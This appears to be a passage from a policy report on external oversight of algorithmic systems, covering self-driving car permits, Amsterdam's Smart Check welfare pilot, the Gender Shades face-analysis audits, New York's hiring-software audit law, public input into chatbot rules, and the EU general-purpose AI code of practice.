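A simple comparison between states is misleading. Arizona had the Uber death, but it had also attracted Uber's test cars. California had the Cruise crash under much stricter rules. Waymo's injury rate is lowest in Austin (0.52) and Phoenix (0.56), two cities in lightly regulated states. But Waymo runs much the same software everywhere, so caution it learned in California may protect people in Texas. NHTSA's recalls also apply in every state.

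Differences between companies under the same rules may be larger. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a study by Chen and Shladover (2024) that compared crash rates within San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human Uber drivers did, and Cruise's crashed more often, though the samples were too small for firm conclusions. Both companies had passed California's review, so a permit evidently did not guarantee a particular level of safety.

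An independent driving test might do more than a review of documents. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested, and it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A test like this could keep a very bad system off the road, but it is not yet clear whether it could distinguish a fairly good system from an excellent one.

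### Driving software and other AI

Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that driving software and chatbots both rely on statistical guesses and fail in ways that are hard to predict. She concludes that companies should not regulate themselves. She also concludes that governments employ too few people who understand the technology to oversee it well, a shortage that giving regulators more powers would not fix.

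California's permit stages are a plausible model for AI because each stage exposes more people only after the developer has gathered evidence from the previous one. They work for cars partly because a fleet grows one vehicle and one city at a time. A chatbot can reach millions of people on its first day, so to create similar stages, a regulator would have to limit the number of users or the tasks the system may perform.

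Self-driving cars also have a natural measure of exposure: miles driven. Regulators know how many miles Waymo drives and have decades of crash records for human drivers. There are no comparable figures for how often people come to harm after taking advice from a chatbot or from a friend. Until someone collects them, nobody could check a developer's claim to a safety record like Waymo's.

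## Welfare, face-recognition and hiring software: what outside scrutiny changed

Mistakes by software that judges people are easier to miss than serious mistakes by self-driving cars, which usually lead to a crash report. If a program marks an honest welfare applicant as a likely fraudster, or drops a good candidate from a shortlist, that person may never learn that a program was involved. Outsiders need the system or its records to measure the harm, so whether it gets measured depends largely on who can demand access.

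### Welfare checks in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

The Dutch national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Rotterdam used a risk model to score welfare recipients for years before journalists examined it. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the model ranked people by their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, credits Lighthouse's 2023 work with eventually forcing the city to suspend the model. But Lighthouse is describing its own influence, and Rotterdam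 had reportedly paused the model in 2021, after criticism from the city's auditors.

Amsterdam tried to do better with a model called Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019. Normally a caseworker reads each benefits application and sends the suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, but applicants may wait longer for their money. Smart Check would eventually have replaced the caseworker who decides which applications to investigate.

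The city trained the model on 3,400 earlier investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcode, and chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. It expected Smart Check to flag fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors, saving €2.4m a year and keeping up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

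Amsterdam defined fairness as an equal burden of wrongful investigation: applicants who have done nothing wrong should be equally likely to be flagged, whichever group they belong to. This is one of many definitions of fairness, some of which conflict. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, with serious errors in 20 applications from the first group and 10 from the second. A model catches half the errors in each group and wrongly flags a tenth of the other applicants. It meets Amsterdam's definition, but only 5 of its 14 flags in the second group are correct, compared with 10 of 18 in the first, so an investigator who trusts every flag equally will be wrong more often about the second group.

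### What the welfare recipients objected to

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other outsiders. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but the council still objected. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. Only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered it disproportionate to run an algorithm over all of them.

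When fraud is rare, a screening model that sounds accurate can still flag more honest people than fraudsters. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a hypothetical model catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones, it flags 24 fraudsters and about 49 honest people. About two-thirds of those facing an investigation would then have done nothing wrong. The argument has limits, because Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud, and a caseworker reading the same applications has the same problem.

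Others probably shared the council's opposition. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions. It reports that even a right of appeal would raise their trust only slightly and would not overcome their basic rejection of the technology. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check.

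The city went ahead anyway. Its elected councillors learned about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start, and one felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them to decide.

### What the pilot measured

In the first tests, in May 2022, the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, although its data excluded nationality and gender. Among applicants who should not have been flagged, it was nearly twice as likely to flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to flag a man than a woman.

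The team tried to correct this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Applicants with a non-Western nationality who had made serious errors counted for less, and those with a Western nationality for more. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and in internal tests it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

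In the pilot, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and a caseworker also reviewed each one. The city wanted to know whether the model was unbiased and outperformed the caseworkers, and it failed on both counts. It flagged more people than before and was no better at finding the applications that deserved attention. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The journalists' own analysis found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not checked.

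The cause of the reversal in bias is unclear. The model was trained on data about people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, who may differ from ordinary applicants. Some of the change may also be due to chance, since 1,600 applications produce only a limited number of wrong flags in each group. Both explanations are reasons to test a system on the people it will be used on before relying on it.

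Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm, and that critics would have been right to object. De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve it. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city shelved the project for good in autumn 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but warned the true total was uncertain because existing staff did much of the work.

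### Oversight working, or a useful tool lost

Smart Check would have paid back its cost in less than three months if it had saved the projected €2.4m a year. But that projection assumed the model would outperform caseworkers, and in the pilot it did not. The city therefore gave up the chance of a better model later, not a tool that was already useful. Another year of work might have produced a better model, although the team had already fixed one bias and then seen a different one appear.

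Stopping the project did not make welfare checks fair, because Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city had measured their mistakes, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm, and found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare system but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. An overseer that can stop the software but has no say over the human procedure it would replace may leave much of the harm in place.

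The recipients raised a concern about discrimination that the approving bodies had not treated as a reason to stop. However, the pilot's failure doesn't prove the recipients right and the experts wrong, because the council objected to profiling applicants at all. It would probably have opposed an accurate model too, so its opposition isn't evidence that it could tell a good model from a bad one. The recipients disagreed with the city about what was acceptable, which a bias test can't settle.

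The council also had no power to stop the project. Amsterdam built the model, tested it and decided its future, so despite its many advisers, the arrangement was closer to developer-led governance. It worked fairly well because the city compared the model with its own caseworkers and took a bad result seriously. The official who made the decision also answered to elected councillors. A company with a product to sell might have launched it while giving its team the extra year.

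The investigation also tried a form of access that could be useful elsewhere. Amsterdam released the model and its documents after a public-records request, but European privacy law prevented it from sharing data about real applicants. So the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. This protects applicants' privacy, but outsiders have to trust the officials to run the tests honestly, and the officials have to be willing to cooperate, which Lighthouse had rarely found in earlier investigations.

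### Face analysis after Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. All three systems classified people in photographs as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru needed no records from the companies, because anyone could pay to use the products.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set from photographs of members of parliament, of whom 45 per cent were women and 46 per cent had darker skin. Some widely used collections of faces had as few as 23 per cent women or 5 per cent darker-skinned people. A product could score well on such a collection while failing badly on darker-skinned women, because it contained so few of them. The researchers therefore calculated a separate error rate for each combination of gender and skin type.

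The systems misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. Two of them misclassified more than 46 per cent of the women with the darkest skin, according to MIT News, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

The researchers sent each company its results in December 2017, without identifying the others, and published all the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving its results, and Microsoft and Megvii took a little over six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named in the first audit.

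| Company | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

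The named companies improved most on the group for which the audit had found the worst results. They barely improved on lighter-skinned men, where they had almost no room to improve. Microsoft and IBM also referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that the audit prompted the changes than the timing alone. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, performed about as well in 2018 as the named companies had a year earlier.

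The comparison with the unnamed companies is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved as well. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose them at random, adding Amazon after learning that it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. The named companies' software may also have improved more on this test than elsewhere. The researchers had not shared the test set, but the original paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild it and tune its product to those faces.

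Even so, this is some of the best evidence that an audit can change AI products without legal force. It helped that the auditors chose their own targets and did not need permission to publish. Naming competitors together also gave each company a reason not to be the last to respond. Fixing the problem helped sales too, because a system that makes fewer mistakes on women's faces is more accurate overall. Public shaming might achieve much less where a fix would cost a company money and bring it no customers, as with cutting emissions at the chemical companies in Responsible Care.

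Independent measurement also mattered after the repair. IBM reported a 3.5 per cent error rate for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. IBM counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident, whereas the auditors counted the software's best guess for every face it detected. Both figures could be correct, but a customer who saw only IBM's would expect far fewer mistakes than the software made at its ordinary setting.

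### Lower error rates and harm in use

A lower error rate does not necessarily mean less harm. Police use of face recognition depends on recognising who someone is, which is a different task from guessing their gender. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms, a majority of the industry's products. When the algorithms judged whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. These results are seven years old and do not describe current products, but they show that progress on the audited task of guessing gender had not removed the problem from the more consequential task of recognising people.

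The number of mistakes also depends on how often people use a system. If a company halves its error rate and the police then run three times as many searches, the number of mistakes rises by half. Better accuracy could itself encourage more searches. Even a perfectly accurate system could harm people if a government used it to identify everyone at a protest.

Fixing a flaw in a system can cause new harm. After the audit, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographers had shared them under open licences, but the people in the pictures had not agreed to have their faces used to train face recognition software.

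The audit contributed to a debate about whether anyone should sell such software to the police. Civil-rights groups and members of Congress cited it, and several American cities banned or restricted face recognition. During the protests for racial equality in June 2020, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft refused to sell to the police until Congress regulated the technology. These decisions probably affected harm more directly than the lower error rates. The audit was only one influence on them, and nobody has measured how many wrongful arrests they prevented.

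### New York's audit law for hiring software

In 2021, New York City enacted Local Law 144, which requires audits of software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. The law took effect in July 2023 after two delays. Employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the audit results on their websites, and tell applicants that they use the software.

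The auditor measures bias with an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the software passes to the next stage divided by the share for the group with the highest rate. If the software passes 50 per cent of white men, the highest rate of any group, and 35 per cent of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.35/0.50, or 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule.

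Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular ratio. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking this law, although doing so may break others. Publishing the ratios was meant to let applicants avoid biased employers and give employers a reason to buy fairer software.

*Null Compliance* (2024) is the best early test of whether employers obeyed New York City's hiring-software law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so compliance may differ in other kinds of work.

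### How employers could leave the law's scope

These figures do not show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law, because an employer needs an audit only if its software replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's narrow definition, software does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions.

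Suppose an employer weights a software score at 40 per cent, an interview at 40 per cent and a work sample at 20 per cent. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the employer needs no audit unless it also lets the score overrule other conclusions. If the employer moves one percentage point from the interview to the score, the same software falls under the law. Few hiring managers measure their own reasoning this precisely, and outsiders can't check it. Two companies may therefore buy identical software but owe their applicants different protections because they describe their procedures differently.

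When the students found no audit, the employer might not have been using such software, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might have been hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* takes its name from this uncertainty. The 14 reports could represent almost complete compliance if only one in twenty of the employers advertising in New York used software covered by the law, but if half did, about nine in ten of those employers were breaking it. Nobody outside the companies knows which is closer to the truth. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

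The published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. At least one employer took down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8, though possibly because it had stopped using the software.

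Employers had a reason to keep bad audit results private, because publishing them could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could in theory cost $547,500 a year. But the city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know exists. The researchers knew of no complaints when they published. This is the problem of unlikely lawsuits in Shavell's model, except that here obeying the audit law also makes a lawsuit more likely.

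The audits also omitted some of the people most at risk. The rules let auditors leave out groups making up less than 2 per cent of the data, because small numbers give unreliable ratios. About 20 per cent of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups. An employer that receives few applications from a group may therefore never have to report how its software treats that group.

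Auditors also could not always examine the software properly. Most employers rent it from a vendor, and the law puts no duties on vendors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore reach quite different results for the same product. Employers may also exclude data from particular periods if they disclose this.

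Applicants gained little they could use. The notices the students found were buried among privacy policies and diversity statements, and none of the reports explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who learned that the software was biased had no general right to a human review and no information about whether human reviewers were fairer.

### A duty on paper and a duty in force

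The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing Local Law 144. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes a state audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published the auditors' conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers among the reasons.

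RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one. The violations were not proven, but such a large gap suggests that the department missed many cases it could have found. The comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, and these are the employers an enforcement agency most needs to find.

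Better inspectors could find employers who plainly owed an audit and had not published one, but an employer could still legally avoid the requirement by giving the software slightly less weight. *Null Compliance* proposes requiring an audit for any product that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Its other proposals include a single public register of audits in a common format and a minimum acceptable impact ratio. The register would let outsiders follow the ratios over time, and the minimum would give a bad result a consequence even if no applicant read the report.

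The choice of auditor would remain a weakness. The law requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still selects and pays the auditor. The same arrangement produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. Even an enforced duty would probably need random re-checks by someone the employer did not choose.

Gender Shades had no legal force but led to changes in three products within months, while New York's law, which carried daily fines, produced 18 audit reports from 391 employers. The difference is partly due to who controlled the audit. New York's employers could declare their software outside the law's scope, choose a friendlier auditor, or keep a bad result off the internet with little risk of a fine, while Microsoft had no such control over Gender Shades.

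Voluntary audits wouldn't necessarily work better for hiring, because outsiders can't see which real applicants an employer's software rejected. Only the employer, the vendor or an authority with the power to demand records can supply that information. Buolamwini and Gebru could test face software from their own computers without such records. A law is therefore more necessary for hiring software than it was for face analysis, provided that it gives someone outside the company the power to demand them.

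No one has measured whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, either. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York to comply. Its applicants there no longer face any bias in the software, but they now depend on human reviewers whom nobody has to audit, much as Amsterdam's welfare applicants do. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. To find out whether the audits also help rejected applicants, researchers would need records of who applied and who was hired, both from employers that publish audits and from those that do not.

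## Who writes the rules: public panels and the EU code of practice

Amsterdam's benefit recipients first saw the plan for Smart Check about two years after the city began designing it. With general-purpose AI, outsiders have sometimes taken part earlier, while companies or officials were still writing the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 members of the public how a chatbot should behave. The European Union invited a similar number of participants to help draft a code of practice for companies that build general-purpose models.

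### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training on these choices makes the preferred kind of response more likely. Anthropic's staff compiled the original list from sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

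In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if the public supplied the principles. The team, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, worked in six steps.

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data.
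2. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add statements of their own. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and ideas that a constitution can't put into effect, such as having the AI report crimes. This left 275 statements.
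4. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers ranked each statement by how widely both groups accepted it.
5. They took the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions.
6. They trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

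The ranking multiplies the share of one group that agrees with a statement by the share of the other group that agrees, which stops one large group from imposing its views on another. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. If 95 per cent of the larger group and half of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, so the statement fails. The larger group had almost twice as many members, so this happens even though nearly four in five participants support the statement.

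It does much less for a small minority. Suppose 5 per cent of the participants in each group reject a statement and everyone else accepts it. The score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so the statement gets in easily, even if those 5 per cent are the people it would hurt. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares the training of AI models with legal reasoning, calls the experiment promising but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is fair for minorities too small or too scattered to form a voting group of their own.

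### How the public's model differed

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour rather than forbid bad behaviour.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
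| School mathematics test, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The two models were equally capable. They differed more on a test of social bias. The test asks questions about people without giving enough information to answer them, so a biased model answers with a stereotype. The public's model had a lower bias score in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

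The ratings in the last two rows use the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. A gap of 22 points means that raters preferred Anthropic's version about 53 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the two models as equivalent on harmlessness, but they report that this difference is only just statistically significant, and it favours the developer's constitution. They label the score "harmfulness" in one table but treat it as harmlessness in the text.

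The lower bias scores are encouraging but hard to interpret. The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so chance in training may explain some of the difference. The model trained on the public's constitution also declined more often to give opinions on political questions. If it was also reluctant to guess about people, it would have scored well on a test where the right answer is often that nobody can tell. That reluctance could still help users, but it would be a narrower improvement than a general fall in prejudice.

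Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write such constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained on them follow individual principles. The public could therefore get a principle into the constitution and see little change in the chatbot's behavior.

When Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from the experiment. This was the only one of the public's ideas it adopted, and the company made that choice itself.

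### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank sets of four possible responses to prompts on sensitive subjects and explain their rankings. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time.

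If this figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the AI model had learned from data on human preferences, so it may have agreed with the participants for reasons unrelated to the written rules. The disagreements mostly concerned political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted changes. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants wanted the chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

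OpenAI's staff then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news item, reports that the changes affected the guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

OpenAI had a reason for keeping the decision. Participants looked at one conversation at a time, so nothing prompted them to consider what would happen if a political campaign used the same permission to send millions of tailored messages. Surveys do have this limitation, but OpenAI designed this one, and a different exercise could have put that problem to the participants and given them time to discuss it.

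### The charge of participation-washing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), published years before either exercise, Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people to make its decisions look legitimate without giving up control. They distinguish three kinds of participation. People may work for a system, often unpaid, as when they label photographs to prove they are human. A company may consult them briefly, or it may form a lasting partnership with them in which both sides benefit and the participants help shape the product.

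By this standard, Anthropic and OpenAI held consultations. Sloane and colleagues doubt that consultation can serve a product meant for use everywhere, because people know their own circumstances and the product soon spreads beyond them. A thousand Americans can say that a chatbot should be honest, but they can't foresee how it will handle a land dispute in Kenya. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and not globally representative.

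Cohen and Suzor think people need the power to challenge a company as well as a chance to advise it. They set out three conditions for this: people can organise, someone other than the company judges complaints against it, and outsiders have independent information. People in both exercises took part as individuals and had nowhere to appeal when the company dropped their ideas.

Both research teams can answer part of the charge. They published their data, and Huang and colleagues also published the code for building the constitution, so anyone can check which popular statements they left out. A company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to do this. The alternative at the time was for staff to write the rules alone. But outsiders can only use the data to criticise a decision, not to reverse it, and nobody has measured whether either exercise reduced harm among people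 who use the products.

### How the European code came about

The AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models legal duties but describes many of them broadly. Providers of the most advanced models, for instance, must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect society as a whole. The code of practice spells out what this involves. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can show that they obey the Act by following the code. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way.

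The EU code of practice combines binding law with broad participation, although participants could only advise. Euronews (2025) reports that the Commission appointed thirteen experts, who began drafting in September 2024. They held plenary sessions and workshops where about 1,000 participants could comment. The experts decided which comments to use, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to approve the result.

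The code went through three drafts. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs of the drafting groups wrote that earlier feedback had led to substantial changes. Some changes between the second and third drafts made the code less demanding.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Providers must assess the risk | Providers consider the risk only under certain conditions |
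| Data sets obtained from others | Providers check them for copyright problems | Providers make reasonable efforts to obtain information |
| Uses of the model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | Providers make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |
| Performance indicators | Included | Removed, with stronger reporting duties instead |

The third draft of the code had two commitments for all providers and sixteen more for providers of the most advanced models. The final code, published on 10 July 2025, has ten commitments for providers of the most advanced models, but one commitment can combine several earlier ones, so the count is a poor measure of how strict they are.

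The drafters reached a compromise on discrimination and other rights violations. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code* explains that the list of risks every provider of an advanced model must assess still leaves out fundamental rights, but providers must also look for other risks that could be systemic. The drafters reasoned that companies building products on a model know better than the model's provider how people will use it. This makes sense for a recruitment tool, but the company that builds the tool may be unable to find or remove a bias that the underlying model learned in training.

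### Who had the drafters' attention

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated how the code was drafted before the final version appeared. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. About half of the invited developers were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said these organisations did not receive the promised minutes.

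Those organisations took part in large online meetings instead. They submitted questions in advance, other participants voted on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Participants couldn't speak unless invited, and they could react to a speaker only with emojis. Campaigners had long asked for their own workshop, and they got one after the third draft. A member of the human-rights group Article 19 said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

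Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that a few leading American companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. By these accounts, campaigners lacked both the information and the place in negotiations that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to have.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers. Both complaints can be true, since a company may be one of a thousand participants and still get more of the drafters' time. Meeting developers separately made sense because they know how their models work and what testing costs, but that doesn't explain why the other participants could not read the minutes.

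It is harder to show that this access changed the text. The campaigners' best evidence is that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. But the drafters might have made this change for legal reasons. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most powerful models, and much weaker software can also discriminate. The definition also mentions fundamental rights, so the campaigners had a legal argument too. Corporate Europe Observatory relied partly on anonymous interviews, and both groups campaign against corporate lobbying.

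Because the code was voluntary, developers could also influence it by threatening not to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A code that none of the leading companies signed would have been nearly useless, so the drafters had a strong reason to satisfy them. The campaign groups could make no similar threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, and others stayed because they feared the text would become even weaker without them.

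IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, as saying that model providers "obtained important concessions". He also said members of the Parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. This suggests that developers influenced the code but didn't get everything they wanted.

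Lobbying had also shaped the AI Act, the law on which the code depends. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) argues that technology companies used frequent, high-level access to officials to keep stricter requirements for general-purpose models out of the Act.

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande studied industry influence in the United States more systematically in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 AI policy experts and recorded the channels of influence each described. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning that companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured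 some goals over others.

These interviews show what informed people believe about industry influence, but not how often it changed a law, and 17 people are too few to compare the channels precisely. If the experts are right about agenda-setting, though, counting the seats at a consultation will miss much of the influence, because companies may have affected the questions before the consultation began.

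### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies as full signatories of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code went beyond the Act.

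Signing a code does not prove that a company will behave better, as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme showed. Unlike that programme, the EU code is backed by a public authority that can investigate signatories and fine them under the AI Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15m or 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

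The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

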